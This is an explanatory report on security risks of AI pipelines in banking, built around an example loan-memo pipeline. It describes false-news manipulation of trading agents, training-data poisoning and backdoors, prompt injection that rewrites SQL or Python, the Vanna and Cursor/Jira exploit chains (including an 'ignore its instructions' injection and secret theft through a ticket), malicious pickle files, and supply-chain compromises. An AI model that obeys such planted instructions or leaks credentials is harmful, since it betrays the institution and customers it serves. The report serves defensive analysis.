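The average was 62%, compared with 14% for a set of prompt injections. One of the five types, selective evidence, is partly a prompt injection because it tells the agent what to do. Without it, the average rises to 64%. The comparison somewhat overstates how much more effective false news is than prompt injection, because the injections were mostly blunt attempts to override the agent's rules, and a quarter of them tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Attackers who tailor an injection to the task can do much better, as the tests on banking agents showed.

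Two of the false events, an arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same. This result is suggestive at best, because it comes from five runs per wording on a single stock. If it holds more widely, the agent was responding to features that make a report sound credible and that any forger can copy.

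The attack's success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. The invented indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because they then had to outweigh real indicators that supported the purchase. In the loan pipeline, a false claim is probably most dangerous when it concerns something the accounts don't cover, such as next year's contracts.

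The financial effect was smaller than the paper's title suggests. Each attack that pushed the agent to buy led it to place orders worth about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. Wang and Saxena then replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, adding a false news item every day. Accounts that received falsely positive news ended up $1,309 richer on average than without the attack, because the market happened to rise and one stock did especially well. Their largest temporary losses were also 7.9 percentage points deeper. Accounts that received falsely negative news ended up $309 poorer on average. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades but not whether they made money. The replay covered one account at a time and left out the effect of its orders on prices, so it could not show the attacks causing a crash.

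#### Small edits to real news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the tone, figures, dates or causal explanations in genuine articles about Bitcoin. The system rewrote edits that were too easy to spot and learned from the trading agent's past reactions which kinds worked. Over 60 days of trading in 2023, the agent made a different decision on 16 days (26.67%).

Those 16 days required altering 69% of the items that the agent retrieved. One component of the attack also changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which an outsider wouldn't normally be able to do. Without that component, the rate fell to 23.33%. The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival attacks increased the return, which suggests that returns over two months are a poor measure of harm.

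Small edits appear to have less influence than invented events, but they are harder to detect. Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for invented ones. A filter that asked a model to remove fabricated passages caught 99.7% of the invented articles but only 35% of the altered ones. An applicant that wants to look financially healthier may well prefer small edits, since a slightly optimistic figure in real accounts attracts less attention than an invented contract.

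#### What reduced the damage

Wang and Saxena first tested larger models. GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators and the apparent agreement between sources, both of which conflicted with data in its context, but false events still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, changed its decisions in 45% of the cases tested, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune when a label marked the false item as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. The main experiment used such labels, so its figures may be too low for agents that treat the labels as a warning.

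Dividing the work among several models helped only in some arrangements. When three analyst models reported to a model that combined their views for a trader model, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When three analyst models debated before the trader model decided, it stayed at 74%, apparently because the debate led them to agree on the false story. The test used only eight stocks and one example of each type of attack. The three analyst models in the first arrangement all drew on the same news, so the improvement came from weighing the story against other evidence, not from confirming it elsewhere.

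Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can solve the problem from the text alone, because a true report of an arrest and a false one can be identical. Zhang and Stadie's results mostly support this. When four models judged passages one at a time, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. The fabricated passages must therefore have differed from real news in some way, which makes Wang and Saxena's argument a little too strong, but a bank doesn't know in advance how many of its articles are false. Source and consistency checks avoid part of this difficulty by using information outside the text.

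### Poisoned training data

False data in a live feed must be present each time they influence a decision, but an attacker who alters the training data changes the model itself. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the loan pipeline, an unusual phrase in the accounts might trigger a favourable memo. The model learns this connection from poisoned examples that show the trigger together with the behaviour, so the examples don't have to contain any command.

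Researchers used to express the difficulty of this attack as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not.

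The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its data. One person could plausibly publish 250 documents, but an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, the share assumed in an earlier experiment, would have to plant about 155,000 of the same length.

The result has limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

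The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

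#### When clean data make the poison stronger

Mixing a suspect batch of data with plenty of good data can make the suspect batch more harmful. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. But a copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

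They suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so training mostly links German to the task of continuing numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple model of the process is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to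 76%, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference. The results may differ because their fine-tuning data always contained a contrast, since they matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused.

Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, an image classifier and data they had poisoned themselves. A supplier's batch could look harmless when a bank tests it alone but create a backdoor once the bank adds its own, very similar loan files. The bank would therefore have to test the model trained on the full mixture.

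#### Fine-tuning or only retrieving

A bank that uses a model only with retrieved documents, without training it, has no fine-tuning data of its own to protect. It still inherits any backdoor that the model maker or an earlier supplier failed to remove, and it can do little to check for one. FS-ISAC notes that poisoned pre-training data can affect everything a model produces. The bank is more immediately exposed through its document store and data feeds, where a single false item can be enough to make an answer wrong.

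A bank that fine-tunes a model has the same exposure, and the data it uses for fine-tuning can also be poisoned. FS-ISAC expects this second kind of poisoning to affect mainly the task the bank trained the model for. A single loan applicant would struggle to exploit it, because an applicant normally contributes one file and one of Clarke and colleagues' models needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor. A data supplier, a contractor who labels examples or a dishonest employee could add hundreds. Older kinds of model are vulnerable too. Zeng and colleagues describe how false cases can gradually shift credit and fraud models that banks keep retraining.

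### An honest error, an old policy and a good rumour

If the applicant's accountant types £2.1 million instead of £1.2 million by mistake, the figure counts as spurious data even though nobody has attacked the bank, because the definition doesn't mention intent. This is sensible because a mistake and a lie make the memo equally wrong, and comparing the figure with another source could catch either. Intent still affects the risk, because a forger picks the figure that decides the loan, while honest errors can make any figure too high or too low.

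An outdated policy is harder to classify. Suppose the store still contains a 2023 lending policy that allowed a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.25. The document accurately records the old rule, and it contains instructions, which the definition of spurious data excludes. But the pipeline retrieves it to find the bank's current rule and gets a false answer, so it makes sense to treat the document as spurious data if it was left there by accident. If an attacker restored it so that the model would apply the old rule, the case would be closer to a stored prompt injection. Either way, a careful reader won't notice the problem unless the document is dated or the bank records which version is current.

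A convincing rumour might also fool a human analyst. If several respected newspapers wrongly report that the food company has renewed, their reports are still spurious data, but the mistake in the memo doesn't come from a weakness particular to the model. Giving the job back to a person who reads the same newspapers wouldn't fix it.

### What the model adds to an old problem

False news moved markets long before language models. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. As Wang and Saxena recount, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

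There is little evidence that false data mislead models more easily than people. Wang and Saxena's study involved no human subjects, and Zhang and Stadie compared false articles with genuine ones rather than models with analysts. A clearer difference is that an analyst who doubts a surprising story with only one source can ring the company or wait a day. In one of Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt systems, a supervising model noted in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The system let the supervising model replace the forecast only when that model's confidence was high, so these doubts usually did not change the forecast. In the loan pipeline, a credit officer could act on such a doubt if the memo mentions it.

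The hackers in 2013 needed control of a trusted account, but with automation an attacker may need only to plant an item that ranks well in a search. Automation also makes lies about small companies more worthwhile, since a model can write a separate false story about each one at almost no cost.

Wang and Saxena's largest concern is that many agents will read the same false item and trade in the same direction at once. Human traders tend to disagree about news, so someone is usually willing to take the other side of a trade, but agents built on a few similar models may disagree less. The same 12 false events changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies, which is some evidence of this, although Wang and Saxena had picked those events because they worked well on their main agent. In lending, the equivalent would be a false report about the food company's finances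 that led several banks to cut the credit limits of all its suppliers in the same week. Wang and Saxena didn't simulate a market of interacting agents, so it is still unknown how many agents it would take to move prices.

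## How inserted data become running code

A language model only produces text, so a command it writes to delete the bank's loan table does nothing until other software sends it to a database. To run code, an attacker needs a program that executes what it receives and a way to reach that program.

The most serious result is remote code execution, in which an attacker remotely runs code of their choice on someone else's computer. The code usually has the same permissions as the program that runs it. On the server behind the loan pipeline, it could read every application, copy the passwords the pipeline uses for other systems, or rewrite credit memos after the model has finished them.

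Inserted data can become running code by three routes:

- **Model output.** The pipeline passes the model's text to an interpreter, a program that carries out written commands. The interpreter could be a database, a Python session or a shell, which runs commands on the computer itself.
- **Files.** Software loads a file that contains instructions as well as data, and carries out the instructions.
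- **Installed software.** The bank installs or connects to a component that an attacker has altered or can take over.

### From a plain request to a database command

At step 4 of the loan pipeline, the bank's instructions ask in ordinary English for the applicant's existing loans and their status. The model turns this into SQL:

`SELECT amount, status FROM loans WHERE customer_id = 4471`

Connecting software then extracts the query from the model's answer and runs it on the database. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes this process in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications around language models. LangChain gives the model a template to complete and takes the query from the result. In the paper's example, the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of command. An outsider with only a chat window could therefore do the same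 without writing any SQL, because the model translated plain sentences into it.

The loan applicant cannot chat with the model, but its accounts are in the context when the model writes the query. The applicant could hide a line in them saying that loans marked "defaulted" are duplicates and should be left out. If the model adds that condition, the memo will show a clean repayment record. The applicant could also request the loans of every company in the same trade, which would bring other customers' debts into the memo. Or it could request a correction to an old loan, so that the model writes a command to change the records instead of reading them.

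The applicant may be able to change the command with false data instead of an instruction. Suppose the accounts falsely state that the company used to be customer 5120, a different company that has always paid on time. A model might look up both numbers and credit the applicant with the other company's record.

In these examples the attacker's commands run only inside the database, which is narrower than full remote code execution. But some databases let an account with broad privileges start other programs on the server, so an attack through such an account can become full remote code execution.

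### What database controls can still do

Parameterised queries rely on a programmer to write the command, but in the loan pipeline the model writes all of it. The bank could put the customer number in a protected blank, but the model would still determine which table the command uses, which conditions it applies and whether it reads or changes the records. The database runs the command because it is valid and comes from an authorised account.

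FS-ISAC recommends parameterised queries against prompt-to-SQL attacks. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, also lists them as a countermeasure, alongside read-only access and output checks. Parameterised queries are a sound defence when the model supplies only the values, but they do little when the model writes the query itself.

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes giving the model a database role that can run SELECT commands but cannot add, change or delete records. The database enforces this restriction even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. But the paper acknowledges that a read-only role may not keep data confidential, because the model can still read whatever the role can read.

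Its second proposal is to have software rewrite each query before the database runs it, so that the query covers only data the user is allowed to see. In the loan pipeline, the software could replace the full loans table with one containing only customer 4471's loans. A query for every company in the trade would then return only that company. The rewriting wouldn't restore the defaulted loans, though, because a query that leaves them out already covers only data the user is allowed to see.

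Fixed query templates also deal with that problem. A programmer writes the few queries that a credit memo needs, and the model can only choose among them and perhaps fill in a date. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) suggested a version of this, in which software extracts the useful strings from a request and sends them to the database purely as data. The customer number should come from the bank's record of the application, because a model that fills it in could still choose 5120.

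| Arrangement | Change the bank's records? | Read other customers' loans? | Leave out the applicant's defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the query, account has full powers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Model writes the query, read-only account | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Read-only account, and software limits the query to one customer | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Fixed read-only templates, customer number from the bank's record | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked in the query |

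The last entry is qualified because the model could still omit the defaults when it writes the memo. Templates also reduce flexibility, which is usually the reason for letting a model write SQL. An analyst exploring the loan book needs to ask questions that nobody anticipated, but a credit memo requires much the same queries every time, so the loan pipeline would lose little.

### When a harmless query leads to harmful code

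Vanna is an open-source Python library that turns questions into SQL. The security firm JFrog found a flaw in the part of the library that draws charts, which it describes in *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024). Vanna first has a model write a query, then runs it. It then sends the model the user's question and the query in a second request, for Python code to chart the results, and runs that code too. Charts were on by default, according to JFrog's formal advisory, *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024).

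The researchers began with a simple injection that told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh. The model did so, but the database rejected the output as invalid SQL, which stopped the attack. They then asked for a valid query that only returned a piece of text, worded as an instruction about the chart code. The query did no harm in the database, but when Vanna copied the query into the second request, the model followed the instruction and added the researchers' code to the chart program, which Vanna ran.

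A read-only account wouldn't have prevented this, since the query changed nothing, and a check for valid SQL wouldn't have either. The dangerous component was the Python session, where the database's permissions had no effect. JFrog advises developers to check the model's output and to run such code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to using the library more safely.

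In JFrog's demonstration, the attacker typed the question directly. The loan pipeline would have the same weakness if it used model-written Python to chart an applicant's cash flow, because the applicant's text would be in the model's context. The case is more than two years old, but *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* still warned in November 2026 about agents that run Python on query results.

#### A support ticket and a coding assistant

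Banks' programmers face a similar risk when they use coding assistants. On August 1, 2025, Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity published an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). It worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker emails a company's support address.
2. The support system turns the email into a ticket in Jira, where programmers keep track of their work. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, notes that companies often connect the two systems this way.
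3. Cursor reads the ticket through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software.
4. The ticket asks the assistant to find a "rotten apple" in the company's code. Its description of an apple matches a common type of access token, which works like a password.
5. The assistant finds a token and includes it in a request to the attacker's website.

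The innocent wording may have helped, since most models in the banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues did not reveal passwords.

The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the ticket could execute code in Cursor, while the summary in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the theft of secrets from the code repository or the programmer's computer. The steps above support the narrower claim of theft, because the assistant only had to search files and contact a website, not run the attacker's program. The difference may be small in practice. Many coding assistants can run commands, so an attacker could put one in a similar ticket, and a stolen token might let the attacker log in and run code directly. A bank whose support desk accepts email from the public could have the same chain of connections.

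### Files that run code when software loads them

Programs often save an object from memory, such as a trained model, by turning it into a string of bytes (serialisation), and rebuild it later (deserialisation). A program can rebuild a list of numbers by copying them back into memory. To rebuild a more complicated object, it may first have to open another file or run a function, so some formats store instructions for doing this.

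Pickle, the format built into Python, is the main example. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a sequence of small commands for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Some commands create a number or a list. Others can import almost any Python function and call it with values from the file. A benign file might call a function that reads the model's parameters, or weights, but a malicious file can call one that passes a command to the operating system.

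The loader executes these commands in order as it reads the file, so the attacker's code runs when a developer loads the model, before anyone prompts it. The code runs regardless of how the model behaves afterwards, and even if the file contains no working model.

Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but pickle is convenient and many tools depend on it. Kellas and colleagues studied models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found that in March 2025 about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Repositories that offered no safer alternative accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

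#### Two malicious models on Hugging Face

Security researchers at ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. When a model was loaded, the code connected to a fixed internet address and let whoever controlled that address send commands to the victim's computer. The researchers reported the models on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

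Its scanner hadn't marked either model as unsafe. One likely reason is that the uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format. ReversingLabs also noticed that the pickle data broke off with an error shortly after the malicious part. To test the effect of such an error, the researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, then damaged it by inserting one byte near the end. The scanner reported an error and missed the dangerous function. Python also reported an error, but only after it had run the code and written the text.

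The scanner checked whether the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, while the loader ran commands as it read them. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to handle broken files.

The two models may have been a trial run. Their unusual compression also prevented PyTorch, the most common software for such models, from loading them with its standard function, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. But the underlying problem remained after the fix. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 describes a malicious file uploaded on March 27, 2026 under the name of a well-known Chinese model. Hugging Face's scanners missed the file because the uploader had wrapped it in another type of archive. halaali198 reported it three days later, and Hugging Face removed it.

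#### Scanners, restricted loaders and plain numbers

Scanners mostly look for functions on a list of known dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using an unlisted function or calling a listed one indirectly. A restricted loader instead refuses every function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

The restricted loader rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, and some software libraries turn it off so that their models will load. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also warns of a flaw in the loader that could let a malicious file run commands on PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction switched on.

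Kellas and colleagues built an alternative that analyzes the source code of each library to identify the functions its models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Rejecting a fifth of harmless models would annoy developers, but a bank that uses only a few models could review those rejected by hand.

Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem. A Safetensors file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains. The format cannot encode function calls, so the loader has nothing to run and needs no list of approved functions. A bug in the loader could still create a vulnerability, but the loader is simple, and independent auditors have examined it.

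By April 2026, Safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face, but pickle files remain because developers who convert a model often leave the old file beside the new one. A bank has to make sure its software loads the Safetensors copy and doesn't run any Python script that comes with it. Safetensors stops a model file from running code on the bank's computer, but the numbers in the file can still contain a backdoor of the kind that poisoned training data create, so the model's answers may still be untrustworthy.

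Other formats are harder to classify. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight model formats that can let an attacker insert code, including the widely used ONNX. Kellas and colleagues agree that someone could abuse ONNX in certain settings, but they knew of no real attacks, and almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle.

The bank's own developers could introduce a malicious model file, since they might download a model to recognise characters in scanned accounts or to run the document search. A loan applicant can't easily give the bank a model file, but could more easily send a spreadsheet with a macro, a small program stored inside an office document. Extraction software that only reads the cells will ignore the macro. The macro could run if the pipeline or a credit officer opens the file in a full office program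 with macros allowed.

#### LangChain: when saved text turns into an object

In December 2025, LangChain's developers fixed a flaw that made it unsafe to load saved data containing model output. LangChain saves its objects as structured text and labels them with a reserved marker. If ordinary data contained the same marker, LangChain failed to flag it as only data. When it loaded the text again, it therefore treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects and built that object.

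According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the most common attack route was prompt injection. An attacker could get the model to put the marker in the extra fields that accompany its answer, which LangChain would save and reload in normal use. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself.

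The attacker could use this to obtain environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and keys. Cyata (2025), the security firm whose researcher reported the flaw, also found an approved type of object that contacts a web address as soon as LangChain builds it. An attacker could choose the address and attach a secret to the request, and so obtain the secret without seeing the model's answer.

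Running code was harder. The approved objects included templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in. Templates in one format, Jinja2, can run Python code when filled in. But Cyata found no way to run the code through loading alone, so the application had to use the template afterwards. For most applications, the confirmed danger was theft of secrets.

The fix marked such data properly, turned off secret lookup by default and blocked Jinja2 templates unless a developer allowed them. But GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (May 2026) reports that some older functions still accepted too many types of object and that some data could avoid the new marking. Applications that reduce incoming data to plain text before passing them to LangChain are unlikely to be exposed to this second flaw.

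### Software the pipeline installs or trusts

Most of the code in a system like the loan pipeline comes from other people. Developers install it as packages from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and each package may install others. A pipeline may also use a model gateway, which passes requests to models from several suppliers and so holds the bank's keys for all of them. Tool servers like the one in Zenity's demonstration connect the model to other systems and often hold passwords too.

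On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, on PyPI. The altered code searched the computer it ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM.

The attackers apparently got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for weaknesses and that attackers had already compromised. PyPA's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, adds that the Trivy compromise exposed a token for publishing to PyPI. The attackers uploaded their versions directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so a bank that reviewed the source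 would not have found the malware.

In one version, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the gateway. Installing the other version was enough to trigger it (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). A bank whose developers had never used LiteLLM could still have been exposed if they had installed another package that depends on it.

LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the altered versions after about 40 minutes, but warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day. A bank checking its records should use the longer period. Even 40 minutes is a risk, because many firms rebuild their software automatically throughout the day and accept the newest version of each package.

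Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it depends on) were not affected, because the image specifies an exact version of each package, a practice called pinning. Pinning protects a bank from a bad new release, but it also keeps old flaws in place until someone deliberately updates. A bank that had pinned LangChain in November 2025 would have kept the serialisation flaw.

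Removing the altered package doesn't undo the theft. LiteLLM advises affected users to treat every credential on the computer as stolen and replace it. At a bank, those credentials could include the keys to its model suppliers' services and the passwords to its lending database.

#### A tool server that anyone on the network could use

A component can also be dangerous without anyone tampering with it. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes a flaw in mcp-atlassian, a popular tool server that connects AI assistants to Jira and to Confluence, a system for shared documents. Once installed, the server accepted connections from the whole local network without requiring a password. Anyone on the network could write files to the developer's computer, take files from it or use it to reach other company systems.

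An attacker who can write files can run code by replacing a file that the computer executes later, such as a start-up script. The attacker does not need to send the assistant any text, because the tool server in this case accepted commands from anyone, not just the model.

### Versions, fixes and known victims

| Component | Date | Route | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanna | Published May 31, 2024 | Model output | Chart feature, on by default | Guide to safer use |
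| Two Hugging Face models | Reported January 20, 2025 | File | Anyone who unpacked and loaded them | Models removed, scanner changed |
| PyTorch restricted loader | Published April 18, 2025 | File | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| LangChain core | Published December 23, 2025 | Model output and file loading | Before 0.3.81; 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| LangChain core, second flaw | Published May 8, 2026 | File loading | Before 0.3.85; 1.0.0 to 1.3.2 | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
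| LiteLLM | March 24, 2026 | Installed software | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Versions removed; clean 1.83.0 released |

None of the advisories and reports on these cases names a bank as a victim. Those on Vanna, LangChain and Cursor describe what researchers showed to be possible. The Hugging Face models and the LiteLLM packages were real malware on public sites, but neither ReversingLabs nor LiteLLM identifies anyone who lost data.

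This is weak evidence that banks escaped. LiteLLM's notice covered the package and how to check for it, so LiteLLM had little reason to list victims there, and a bank that replaced its credentials in time might never mention the incident publicly. Many banks also buy their AI systems from suppliers, who may have installed the altered package without the bank knowing that the product included it.

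### Attacks that never involve the model's judgement

The Vanna and Cursor attacks depended on the model following text that it should have treated as data. Better training, clearer markers around documents and filters for hidden instructions would make such attacks less likely to succeed. These measures would also help when an attacker uses prompt injection to reach the LangChain flaw, but only the software update removes the flaw.

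The same defences do not stop a malicious pickle file or an altered package. Python runs the code when it loads the file or package, so the attack does not depend on manipulating a model. The code may run on a developer's laptop months before the pipeline receives its first loan application, so there may be no prompt or answer for a monitoring system to inspect. An attack success rate of zero in a prompt injection test is therefore no evidence that the bank's packages are safe.

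These attacks also differ in who can carry them out. Any applicant can put a hidden line in its accounts and hope it changes the database query. To get code in through a model file or a package, an attacker has to publish something the bank's developers will download, or break into a supplier whose software they already use. That usually takes more skill, but its success doesn't depend on how a model responds.

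Conversely, safeguards on model files and packages don't protect the queries a model writes. A bank could load only Safetensors files and pin every package to a version it has checked, and the model at step 4 could still write a query that leaves out the applicant's defaulted loans.

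## Why shared platforms attract attackers

The attackers who altered LiteLLM did not have to choose a bank, because the same packages would steal credentials from any firm that installed them. Financial regulators worry that banks' use of AI will give attackers more targets like this. The condition behind the worry is concentration, the dependence of many institutions on the same few models, cloud services or software components. The argument runs as follows:

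1. Many banks use the same few platforms.
2. An attack that works on one client of a platform often works on the others.
3. Most of the cost of an attack goes into developing it, and each further attempt is cheap.
4. The attacker's expected return therefore rises with the number of clients.

The conclusion follows if the average attempt earns more than it costs. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and official reports assert them more often than measure them.

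### When an attack pays

Take an invented product that drafts credit memos for many banks, and a criminal group that wants to attack it. Developing the attack costs $500,000, and each attempt on a bank costs another $5,000. Only 2% of attempts succeed, but each success brings in $1 million. An average attempt therefore earns $20,000 and nets $15,000. If the group attacks every client once, its expected profit is:

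profit = n × (p × G − c) − F

Here n is the number of clients, p the success rate, G the gain from a success, c the cost of an attempt and F the development cost. With 33 clients the group expects to lose $5,000, and with 34 it expects to make $10,000.

| Success rate | Average net gain per attempt | Clients needed | Expected profit from 500 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15,000 | 34 | $7 million |
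| 1% | $5,000 | 100 | $2 million |
| 0.5% | $0 | It never pays | Loss of $500,000 |

Halving the success rate cuts the net gain by two thirds, because each attempt still costs $5,000. At a 0.5% success rate, an attempt only breaks even, so the attacker can't recover the development cost however many clients they target.

The attack also has to carry over from one bank to another. If it suits only one client in four, and the group can't tell in advance which ones, the overall success rate falls to 0.5% and the attack never becomes profitable. It also never becomes profitable if the group has to spend another $15,000 adapting it to each bank.

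### How many banks share a platform?

According to the Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a few companies dominate the markets for AI chips and cloud services, and some of them also supply models. The board considers some concentration hard to avoid, because an AI provider's costs per client fall as it grows. A bank can depend on a large cloud company it has no contract with, because specialised AI suppliers often run their products on the same clouds.

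A regulator can't tell from this description of the market how many banks rely on any one model. The October survey's figure for third-party systems doesn't show this either, because it doesn't indicate whether UK firms bought from the same suppliers.

It is also unclear whether the market will become more concentrated. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board expected high training costs, scarce chips and large technology companies' investments in AI developers to favour concentration, and freely available models and more competition in chips to work against it. Both sets of forces have since grown stronger. The board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that cheap, capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have arrived, but also that more companies now control both the models and the computers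 that run them.

For the 2025 report, the board surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that their monitoring was at an early stage. Only a few authorities asked firms how critical their AI applications were. The board's proposed indicators include the number of financial firms using each widely used model, which is the figure needed for this argument. In June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), still described few standard measures of such dependence and uneven coverage by supervisors.

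In a 2024 working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests, indirectly, that a good many investors probably use ChatGPT. The paper concerns trading, so it reveals little about how many lenders share a model.

### Does an attack carry over?

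The case is strongest when banks run identical software. A malicious package does the same thing on every computer that loads it, and a flaw in a hosted product, such as the one behind EchoLeak, exists for every customer until the supplier fixes it. The IMF warned in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026) that common software and shared providers can leave many institutions vulnerable at once. In April 2025 the Bank of England said the whole system would be vulnerable if systemically important firms widely used AI models with the same cyber weaknesses. Neither institution tested how often an attack on one firm works on another.

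Prompt injections are less certain to carry over from one bank to another, because each bank adds its own instructions, documents and tools to the model. In the experiments described earlier, Wang and Saxena's false news events worked on models from several companies, but Chang and colleagues' tuned retrieval prefix rarely worked on a model it wasn't made for. Both experiments tested attacks across different models, whereas banks on a shared platform use the same model. A more direct test would be to send one malicious PDF through several banks' pipelines built on that model.

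A loan applicant can easily try the same attack on several lenders, because companies often apply to more than one with the same accounts. The attack seems more likely to work on more than one lender if they all bought the same drafting product, with the supplier's standard instructions, than if each built its own pipeline on a rented model.

### Is most of the cost in the development?

An attacker who wants to manipulate a commercial model can usually rent the same model and practise on it. Failed attempts at this stage cost little, and banks don't see them. With software flaws too, the expensive part is normally finding the flaw and learning to exploit it. This supports the idea that attacks have a large fixed cost, although the official reports don't measure how attackers divide their spending between development and individual attempts.

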